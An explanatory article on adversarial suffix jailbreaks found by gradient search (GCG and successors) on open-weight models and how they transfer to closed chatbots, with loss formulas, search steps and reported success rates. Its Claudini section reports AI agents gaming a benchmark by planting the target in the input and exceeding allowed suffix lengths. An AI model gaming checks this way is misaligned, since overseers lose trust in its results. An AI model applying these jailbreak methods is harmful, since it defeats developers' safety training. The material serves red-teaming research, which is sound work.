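# Adversarial attacks found on open-weight models that transfer to closed models

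## What does it mean for an attack to transfer?

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed, often with an algorithm's help, to make the model produce something its developer trained it not to produce. The strongest methods for building these inputs require a copy of the model, which the companies behind the large commercial chatbots do not release. But an attacker can build the input using a different model that anyone can download, then paste it into the commercial chatbot, where it sometimes works too. Researchers call this transfer, and they saw it in image classifiers nearly ten years before they saw it in chatbots.

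### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely how likely that token is to come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product of these steps:

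p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.18, their product. So an attacker who wants a particular reply can measure how likely the model is to give it, and how that probability changes as the prompt changes.

A model turns its input into probabilities using its weights, the (usually billions of) numbers that training adjusts. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts all the weights by a small step to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses the same calculus to find how the probability of the wanted reply would change if the *input* changed slightly. This calculation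 has to be carried back through every layer of the network, which is impossible without the weights.

### Refusals, and who holds the weights

A model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse and prejudice in that text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual remedies. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on tasks that come with written instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference optimisation, they train it towards the answers that human raters preferred. Models learn to refuse during this later training, which makes a reply to a forbidden request far more likely to open with an apology than with "Sure". Zou and colleagues regard this training as an after-the-fact repair to a model that can already generate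 the harmful text.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or API run by its developer or a licensed host. White-box access means having the weights, which makes it possible to compute gradients and see everything that happens inside the network. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. Outsiders usually have white-box access to open-weight models and black-box access to closed ones, but access depends on the person as well as the model. A closed model's developer has white-box access to it, and someone who chats with an open-weight model on a website has only black-box access.

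A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who puts instructions in text the model reads. For example, a stranger could email someone whose assistant program reads their messages, and include instructions to forward the inbox elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the model obeys. Carlini and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker doesn't need to be stealthy, whereas injected text may have to satisfy tighter constraints.

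Many jailbreaks are handwritten stories or role-plays, but most of the attacks discussed here use adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that an algorithm finds and the attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged request. A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea of universality from earlier work on images and warned that once someone publishes a universal string, people with no skill and no access to any weights can use it.

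An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. This is different from universality, which is about whether an attack works across requests. The model the attacker uses in place of the real target is called the surrogate. The attacker chooses a surrogate whose weights are available, searches on it for a string that works, and then sends that string to the target, without ever using the target's weights.

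### Counting successes

Nearly every claim about transfer relies on an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack obtains compliance. A human or automated judge decides which answers count as compliance, and the choice of judge can affect the ASR as much as the attack does. A simple judge searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer without them as a success. A harmfulness classifier, a second model that reads the answer and estimates whether it contains the harmful material, takes more compute to run. The five answers below are invented.

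| Answer to a forbidden request | Refusal-phrase matching | Harmfulness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | failure | failure |
| "Sure, here is how to do it:", then nothing | success | failure |
| "Sure!", then a paragraph of gibberish | success | failure |
| Correct and complete instructions | success | success |
| "I'm sorry you're in this position", then correct instructions | failure | success |
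| **ASR** | **60%** | **40%** |

The phrase matcher can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. The first error matters more here because gibberish strings tend to produce gibberish answers, and the matcher counts a useless answer as a successful attack if it contains no apology.

Real experiments have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word anywhere. This test was wrong in fewer than ten of the cases they read by hand. In one, the model swore at the user, as the attack demanded, then explained that it was only joking and had been programmed to be polite. Classifiers also make mistakes, and an optimiser will find them if its goal is to satisfy the classifier. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) considered using a neural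 toxicity classifier as the goal of its search, but the search returned text that fooled the classifier without being toxic in any real sense. An ASR is therefore hard to compare with any other unless its judge is described.

### From images to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered images that a network had classified correctly, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then misclassified them. The same altered images also fooled other networks, for which the alterations had not been computed, but much less often when those networks had been trained on different data. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), ranks transfer as easiest between networks of the same design trained on different data, harder between different designs for the same task, and hardest between networks for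 different tasks.

Transfer became a practical method of attack with *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The attacker in the paper knows nothing about the target's design or training data and sees only the label it gives to each input. The attacker starts with a few images (ten of each digit, for a target that reads handwriting), gets the target's labels for them, and uses these to train a surrogate, which the paper calls a "substitute". The attacker then makes new images by slightly altering the old ones in the directions where the surrogate's output is changing, since the boundary between two labels is likely to lie there, and gets the target's labels for those too. After several rounds, the surrogate's boundaries roughly match the target's. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can use standard methods to compute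 adversarial images on it, which they then send to the target. Papernot and colleagues tested this on classifiers that three commercial services had trained for them. MetaMind's misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that the surrogate did not have to be the same type of model as the target. Deep neural networks and logistic regression, a far simpler statistical method, could both serve as surrogates for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

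Those attackers had to train their own surrogate, which is cheap for a small image classifier but very expensive for anything like a modern chatbot. Attackers can avoid that expense by downloading an open-weight language model and using it as the surrogate.

Wallace and colleagues extended both universality and transfer to text. They used gradients to search for a sequence of six tokens that would make GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, produce racist statements whatever text followed it. They ran the search on the smallest version, with 117 million weights, and 63% of 100 samples from that model contained an explicitly racist statement. The same six tokens gave 58% on the 345-million-weight version. One of the tokens was the name of a racial group, so they tried it alone as a control. Only 2% of those samples were explicitly racist, so that token alone didn't explain the effect. The two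 models have the same maker and much the same training, which puts this transfer at the easy end of the survey's scale.

Their attacks transferred less well to systems that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. They looked for a string which, placed before any paragraph, would make the system answer every "who" question with the same name. The string succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model it was built on, and 21.9%, 4.2% and 15.4% of the time on three models with different designs. They then built a new string on two surrogates at once, which shared a design but were trained from different random starting points. This string succeeded less often on the design it was built on (34.4%) but more often on all three of the others (28.9%, 7.3% and 33.5%). A search on a single model picks up that model's quirks along with whatever the models have in common, and a second surrogate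 filters out some of the quirks.

Jones and colleagues tested transfer under conditions closer to those of someone attacking a commercial model. They wrote a search algorithm called ARCA, which changes one token at a time, and used it to find short prompts that GPT-2 continues with abuse. They then sent 100 of these prompts to davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. In half the cases, GPT-3's output began with the same token as GPT-2's. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic, and 4% were identical to GPT-2's. People sometimes summarise the result as "half of them worked", but that figure counts only matching first tokens. Most readers want to know how often the prompts produced toxic output, which was 21% of the time.

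Even that figure includes some prompts ARCA found on GPT-2 that are just English, such as "winners and", which any model that has read enough English will complete with "losers". These prompts meet the definition of transfer, but they don't expose a hidden defect shared by the two models. GPT-2 also hadn't been trained to refuse anything, so these experiments don't show how well a string would work on a model with safety training.

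### Why text looked hard to attack

An attacker can follow a gradient in tiny steps to alter an image, because pixels can take nearly any value and the result is still a valid image. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed gradually. The gradient may point from one token towards a spot in the model's internal space where no token exists, and the nearest real token may have a quite different effect. Trying every string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens.

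In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested whether existing automatic searches could get past safety training. They ran ARCA and an older method, GBDA, against three models with downloadable weights: GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens and had to obtain between one and three tokens of toxic text. A chat program puts its own markers around the user's message, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens before the reply. In that respect the test was stricter than that of Jones and colleagues. With the inserted tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded on 84% of attempts against GPT-2, 61% against LLaMA and 8% against Vicuna, while GBDA succeeded on 1% against Vicuna. With the inserted tokens before the question, the rates against Vicuna were 6% for ARCA and 0% for GBDA. All these figures come from the lenient judge,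 which counted a swear word followed by an apology as a success.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that attacks on safety-trained models were failing because the search algorithms were weak, not because the training worked. To test the algorithms, they used brute force, trying up to a million token sequences per case, to collect problems on GPT-2 for which they knew that some input produced a certain rare output. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even when the algorithms could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%, so their failure to find an attack doesn't show that a model is safe.

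Carlini and colleagues also attacked open models that accept images as well as text, because an attacker can change an image in tiny steps, unlike text. Adversarial images produced the toxic text in 100% of attempts against all the image-reading models they tried, several of which were built on Vicuna. The models could still produce toxic text, which gave the researchers a second reason to conjecture that a better search over text would elicit it too. The following month Zou and colleagues published such a search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose token swaps. Some of the suffixes it found on open models also worked on closed chatbots.

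Almost all of these researchers said they were working for the defence. Szegedy and colleagues found that feeding the altered images back into training helped the network. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that adversaries could use their tool against deployed systems, but judged that risk smaller than the gain in transparency and in faults fixed before release. Carlini and colleagues wanted stronger attacks because a defence tried only against weak ones has hardly been tested. These are reasonable arguments, but the work depends on having weights to study, and attackers depend on them too. Anyone who can download a model can look for strings that break related closed models, or for training methods that would stop such strings from working. It is still disputed whether open models have helped attackers or defenders more.

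## How does gradient search on an open model produce a jailbreak?

Zou and colleagues' GCG search starts from a request the model would refuse, followed by a placeholder suffix such as a row of exclamation marks. It replaces one suffix token at a time, hundreds of times, and keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to begin its reply in a particular way. Because the search requires gradients, the attacker runs it on an open-weight model.

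### The target of the search

An optimiser needs a single number to minimise, called the loss. Zou and colleagues use a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that has started this way will usually carry on with the forbidden material. If the loss were instead based on one specific harmful answer, the attacker would have to write out that answer beforehand, the model might be far more likely to word it differently, and the resulting suffix wouldn't help with other requests.

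The restatement matters. If the search aimed only for the word "Sure", it could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, since a model will happily begin a joke with "Sure". The loss is

loss = −log p(target opening, given the request and the suffix)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give terms of about 0.69, 0.92 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of about 1.7. If the model were certain to produce the opening, the loss would be zero.

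### One step of GCG

The ideal method would try every single-token swap and keep the best one. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this would take about 640,000 runs of the model for each step. GCG uses the gradient to cut that number to a few hundred.

Inside the software, each token starts out as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model uses this list to look up the token's embedding, the set of numbers that represents the token in the rest of the network. A token that is 99% one word and 1% another doesn't exist, but the arithmetic still works for one, so the attacker can calculate how the loss would respond if any of the zeros rose slightly. One pass backwards through the network gives this figure for every vocabulary entry at every position in the suffix. A step then goes as follows:

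1. At each position, list the k tokens whose gradient entries are most negative. These are the tokens that, according to the gradient, would reduce the loss most.
2. Draw a batch of B swaps at random from all the lists together. Each swap changes one token at one position.
3. Run the model on each of the B altered suffixes and compute its actual loss.
4. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss, and use it to start the next step.

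The third item is there because the gradient gives only a rough estimate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the estimate out:

predicted loss = current loss + gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

This formula predicts the loss at the new token by extending the slope at the current token in a straight line. The actual loss is curved, so the prediction is good for tiny changes but can be badly wrong for a jump to a different token. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) measured the error for a related attack on document retrieval instead of chatbots. The swap that the gradient ranked first was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time.

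GCG computes the true loss before making a swap, so a bad prediction usually only wastes one try. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one, which takes less compute to produce, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

GCG builds on earlier methods. HotFlip (2017) made whichever swap the gradient ranked first. AutoPrompt (2020) computed the true loss of several candidate swaps, but only at one position chosen in advance. GCG uses the same number of model runs to test swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

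### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model has a vocabulary of five words (bim, dax, fep, lug and wug), and the attacker wants it to reply "Good morning". The suffix has two positions and currently reads "dax dax". The suffix's loss is 3.0, so the model gives that reply about 5% of the time. The attacker can make eight single-word swaps.

| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss | Chance of "Good morning" |
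|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 → bim | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Position 1 → fep | 2.1 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Position 1 → lug | 2.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Position 1 → wug | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Position 2 → bim | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Position 2 → fep | 1.9 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Position 2 → lug | 3.1 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Position 2 → wug | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5% |

GCG starts without the values in the last two columns. With k = 2, it lists bim and fep at position 1, and fep and bim at position 2. If the batch size is three and the random draw leaves out bim at position 2, GCG runs the model on the other three candidates, gets losses of 3.4, 1.9 and 1.4, and keeps "dax fep", which has the lowest loss. This raises the chance of the target reply from 5% to 25%.

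HotFlip would have put bim in position 1, because the gradient predicted a loss of 1.2, and the attack would have got worse. AutoPrompt would have avoided this, but if it had happened to choose position 1, it could have done no better than 15%. GCG also missed the best swap, which was to put lug in position 2. That would have given 33%, but the gradient predicted that it would raise the loss, so GCG left it off the list of candidates. The swap may make the list later, because GCG computes a new gradient after every swap.

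### The real scale

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, k = 256, a batch size of 512, and 500 steps. The lists therefore hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps at each step, and GCG scores about a tenth of them. Over a full run, it scores 256,000 candidates out of the roughly 10^90 suffixes possible with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Scoring takes most of the computing time. Building the lists takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas scoring the batch takes 512 forward passes (*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, 2024). In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) needed 122 hours to build separate suffixes for 100 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained chatbot from Meta, with 1,000 steps for each. That is about 73 minutes per request, which is slow but feasible for a hobbyist with the right hardware.

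### Making one suffix work more widely

A suffix built this way is fitted to one request and one model. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for 25 different requests, each with its own "Sure, here is" opening, and look for swaps that lower the total. They scale each request's gradient to the same length before adding them, so that no single request dominates the choice of candidates. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25.

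The search also sums gradients across several models. This is easy when the models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because their gradients then have one entry for each token of the same vocabulary and can be added. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco, all chatbots fine-tuned from LLaMA, share a tokenizer. Methods that search over embeddings can't combine models so easily, because each model has its own embeddings.

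A longer search can make a suffix transfer less well. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models and tracked how well it worked on other models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and success on the other models rose. In the second half, the loss barely moved and success on the other models fell. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, in which the search had probably exhausted the weaknesses that many models share and was now fitting the quirks of its four source models. An attacker who wants the suffix to transfer would therefore do better to stop early, but can't tell when from the loss alone.

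### How well it worked on the source models

To measure success, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods that treat text as continuous, PEZ and GBDA. These two adjust blends or embeddings of tokens, then must convert the result back into real tokens.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three tests. In the "exact string" test, the model had to output a given harmful string word for word. In "own suffix", a separate suffix was built for each request, and the model had to make a reasonable attempt at the request. In "universal", one suffix was built on 25 requests and tried on 100 new ones.

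| Method | Vicuna-7B: exact string | Vicuna-7B: own suffix | Vicuna-7B: universal | Llama-2-7B-Chat: exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat: own suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat: universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 | 57 | 56 | 84 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The continuous methods almost always failed, which fits what Carlini and colleagues had found for GBDA a month earlier. AutoPrompt did as well as GCG at getting Vicuna to comply with requests, so existing tools were already good enough to attack a weakly protected model. GCG did better on Llama-2 and in the exact-string test, which requires a much more precise search.

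On Llama-2, one universal suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to find it, but suffixes tailored to individual requests worked on only 56%. A perfect search would not produce this result, because the search for each tailored suffix could also have found the universal one. Much of the work on GCG since 2023 has studied why the search falls short.

### Where GCG falls short

Liao and Sun found that GCG often discards suffixes that work. They recorded every candidate during a search on Llama-2 and tried each one, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. Some suffixes with a low loss failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. When a low-loss suffix failed, the first token of "Sure, here is how to…" was still unlikely, but the later tokens had become likely enough to keep the total loss low. The model began with "Sorry" instead, and the rest of its reply stayed a refusal.

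Trying all the candidate suffixes raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 20% to 77% of 30 requests, and found an average of 12,320 working suffixes for each request that was jailbroken. The comparison favors the new method, which gets many thousands of tries at each request and needs only one to succeed, while plain GCG gets one try. An attacker can make that many tries on their own copy of a model, but not easily on a model that someone else runs.

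Liao and Sun then used the working suffixes to fine-tune a language model, AmpleGCG, that takes a request and writes suffixes for it. It could write 200 in about four seconds. For 99 of 100 test requests, at least one of 200 suffixes jailbroke Llama-2. These included most of the 56 requests for which the search had found no working suffix. With this method, the compute-intensive search is needed only once, to build the training set.

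In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined the oddity in the Llama-2 results. They built one suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. The suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time on Llama-2 and 2% on the newer Llama-3. The best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests on Llama-2 and 18% on Llama-3. It had been built for one request on one model, without the summing that Zou and colleagues thought necessary, though fewer than 10% of suffixes were this general. Some of the gap arises because the best suffix was chosen on the same 50 requests used to score it. This choice can't explain the whole gap, because even the average suffix did better on the full set of requests than suffixes did on their own requests.

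Huang and colleagues suggest that the search stops far from the best solution and that its results vary a lot between runs, so it helps to generate many suffixes and choose the best. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) builds on a similar idea by replacing one long GCG search with many short ones and selecting which suffixes to continue. Huang and colleagues also suspect that "Sure, here is" is a poor target, and that suffixes that work on everything work by switching off refusal in general.

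### Aiming at the refusal itself

If a suffix works by switching off refusal, an attacker can search for that effect directly. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had identified a direction in a model's internal activations that largely determines whether it refuses. To find it, researchers average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for activations along this direction to the loss, in a method they call IRIS:

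loss = (1 − β) × (−log p of the target reply) + β × (sum of squared activation along the refusal direction)

The sum runs over the model's layers at the last token of the prompt, and β = 0.75 worked best. IRIS also replaces the stock "Sure, here is" target with the reply the model gives when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. On Llama-3, success with one suffix per request rose from 2% for plain GCG to 58%. Most of this gain came from the refusal penalty, and only a little from the new target. IRIS uses a model's activations as well as its gradients, so it too needs white-box access.

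*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) drops the target text and searches only for suffixes that change the refusal activations. After 200 steps, its best version succeeded on 91% of test prompts, compared with 76% for GCG. Both figures come from refusal-phrase matching, so they are weaker evidence than the Llama-3 result.

*TAO-Attack* changes both the loss and the choice of swaps. Models often begin with "Sure" and then refuse, so the loss first penalises refusals that come after that opening. Once the opening appears reliably, the loss penalises harmless text that follows it, which pushes the search towards other continuations. Xu and colleagues noticed that GCG's ranking of swaps favours tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because a long step in roughly the right direction gets a large predicted reduction in loss. But the prediction is a straight-line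 estimate, which is least reliable for long steps. TAO-Attack therefore selects tokens that lie in the right direction first, and considers the length of the step only among those.

The adversarial tokens don't have to come at the end. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens before the request. This raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 94% to 71%, so neither position is always better. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserts tokens at chosen points inside the request.

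*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links the success of universal suffixes to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Adding a reward for drawing attention to the suffix made suffixes built on one request between 1.1 and 5 times as universal as GCG's. But when Eddoubi and colleagues put the adversarial tokens before the request, the attack still succeeded even though most layers attended mainly to the harmful request. Attention may therefore explain how suffixes work, but not how jailbreaks work in general.

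### Are the newer methods really better?

The papers' own figures make it hard to tell which attack is strongest. For plain GCG with one suffix per request on Llama-2, Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 56%, Xu and colleagues 54%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40%, Huang and colleagues 34%, and Liao and Sun 20%. All five took their requests from AdvBench but used different samples and judges. AmpleGCG scores 99% on Llama-2 in its own paper and 28% in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. In that comparison, TAO-Attack and I-GCG, an earlier successor to GCG, both reach 100% on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, so those models are now too easy to attack to show which of the two is stronger.

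*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 methods and then had AI agents try to improve on them. Each method had the same amount of computation to find a 15-token input that made a model output ten random tokens instead of harmful text. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the test measures only how well a method optimises. The researchers removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts of the methods, so a low rank doesn't prove that a method is bad at jailbreaking.

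The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code. It started with the code and results of all 33 methods. In each round it used the earlier results to design a new optimiser, then ran it. It did 100 such experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B, all open-weight models. For comparison, the researchers gave 25 of the published methods 100 rounds each of automatic tuning, which adjusts a method's settings but not its design. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on targets not used in the agent's experiments or the tuning.

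| Method | Average over five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG as published | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG after tuning | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| Best published method, untuned | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.41 |
| Best published method after tuning | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Claude's version 82 | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

On this task, tuning GCG's settings improved results about as much as three years of newer attacks did with their default settings. *Claudini* therefore recommends that researchers compare new attacks with tuned versions of the old ones.

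Claude's optimisers were clearly better on average, and version 82 beat plain GCG on both models the agent had never worked with. But version 82 did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

The agent depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. When the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access, its lowest loss on the Qwen training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. It still found Probe Sampling, a published way to speed up GCG, online and downloaded a small Qwen model to run it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had only GCG, it mostly adjusted the method's settings and reached a loss of 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the library.

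Version 82 combines published methods. Its core is ADC, which represents each position as a blend of tokens and gradually narrows the blend to one token. Claude added a trick for rescaling gradients, then tried dozens of settings. Version 82, the most effective optimiser in the study, belongs to the continuous family, which had looked hopeless in 2023. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as replacing tokens at random after a long stretch without progress.

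The agents also cheated. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the input was longer than the target, so it could start the search with the target already in the input. This gave a very low loss without improving the optimiser, and the researchers excluded it. In a separate run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and restarting from its previous best answers. Its training loss fell sharply, but its results on unseen targets did not improve. Human supervision and held-out tests were still needed to distinguish real improvements from tricks.

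The new optimisers also worked on tasks they were not built for, including prompt injection against an open model trained to resist it. In that test, the researchers ran the algorithm afresh on the new model, with full access to its weights, rather than reusing strings found on another model. *Claudini* gives the algorithm's need for gradients as a reason to expect limited misuse. A better optimiser could still help someone who builds suffixes on an open model to use on a closed one, but a lower loss on the open model doesn't guarantee better transfer. The suffixes of Zou and colleagues began to transfer less well while their loss was still falling.

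## What did the 2023 attacks on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude show?

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues tested five closed models with adversarial suffixes built on open-weight chatbots. When they tried several suffixes on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 87% of the requests and Claude 2 with 2%, with the other three models in between. A later test on 13 open models found that such suffixes usually fail to transfer, especially to models trained with preference optimisation. The two tests mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

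### The transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues built three suffixes. The first two came from separate GCG runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, with different random seeds. The third came from a run on both Vicunas, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B at once. Each run used 25 harmful requests and 500 steps, and the researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss. They added the suffixes to 388 requests that the runs had not used.

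The targets were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude Instant 1 (labelled "Claude 1" in the paper); and PaLM-2, the Google model behind Bard. The paper includes example conversations with Bard itself but no success rate for it.

One control sent the request alone, and the other added a plain instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". The second control matters because the suffixes contained some meaningful text. One included a fragment that roughly asks the model to restate the first sentence with "Sure" in it. If asking for "Sure" in ordinary English worked just as well, the gradient search would be unnecessary.

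The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Added to the request | Suffix built on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | – | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes | Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
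| All three suffixes joined together | Both sets | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble (any suffix works) | Both sets | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The plain instruction to say "Sure" had little effect, so the suffixes do more than ask for that word. Apart from Claude 2, GPT-4 had the smallest gap between the plain instruction and the suffixes. GPT-4 also complied with 8.0% of the requests, about 31 of them, when the researchers added nothing, so the suffixes don't account for all of its 46.9% compliance rate.

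The suffix built on both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded 37.6% of the time on Claude 1, compared with 2.6% for the Vicuna suffixes, but it did slightly worse than them on GPT-4. Only one run included Guanaco, so it is hard to tell whether the more varied source models helped or the run was just lucky.

Zou and colleagues also tried the suffixes on open models of similar size. They report success rates close to 100% on several models that they had not used in the search, and a much lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. On one of the several, Pythia-12B, the plain "Sure, here's" instruction also worked nearly every time, so that result is little evidence of the suffixes' effect.

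People often quote different success rates from this paper because it contains several. Its introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while its overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, so whether the attack worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-4 depends on which figure is used. The revised version, which adds Carlini and Nasr as authors, still contains all of these figures. The table is the safest to quote, since the paper explains how the researchers obtained each row.

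### Counting any success

The ensemble had four suffixes, the three short ones and the long one made by joining them. The researchers tried them in turn and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. On GPT-3.5 the joined suffix scored 79.6% alone, so the three short ones added only 7 points. The gain was larger on PaLM-2, where no single suffix did better than 36.1% and the ensemble reached 66.0%.

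Joining the suffixes made the attack less successful on GPT-4. With so much strange text added, the model more often failed to interpret the request and responded with a clarifying question.

Zou and colleagues gave PaLM-2 more chances to comply than the other models. They set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the same answer every time. They left PaLM-2 on its default settings, under which answers vary, because those settings produced harmful answers more often. They checked eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

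Eight tries can make a weak attack look much stronger. If every request had a 5.4% chance of success on each try, about 36% of requests would succeed at least once in eight tries, matching the best single suffix's score on PaLM-2. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average success rate per try could have been anywhere from 5.4% to 36.1%. With four suffixes and eight answers each, the ensemble had up to 32 chances per request. The controls presumably also had eight tries and scored zero, so the suffixes did work on PaLM-2, but the 66.0% for PaLM-2 isn't comparable with the 46.9% for GPT-4.

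Counting an attack as successful if any of four messages works makes sense from an attacker's perspective, because sending all four takes almost no effort, but it is a poor measure of how well a typical suffix transfers.

One of the researchers raised the success rate further by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5. The attack then worked on nearly all of them. Replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial" was often enough.

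### Why did Claude 2 resist?

The ensemble's 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 means the model complied with about eight of the 388 requests. It complied with none in either control, so the suffixes had some effect, but a tiny one.

Zou and colleagues suggest that a filter may have lowered the score. In Claude's chat app, something appeared to check the text before the model saw it, and many requests got no answer. But they add that the API had no such filter. They also set the Claude models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. Normally only API users can change this setting, so the researchers probably measured the 2.1% through the API. If so, the filter doesn't explain the low score.

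They also point out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which might help its suffixes transfer to OpenAI's models more than to others. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the ensemble succeeded on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1, which Anthropic made, as it did Claude 2. Something about Claude 2 made it harder to attack with these suffixes, but the cause can't be identified from this experiment.

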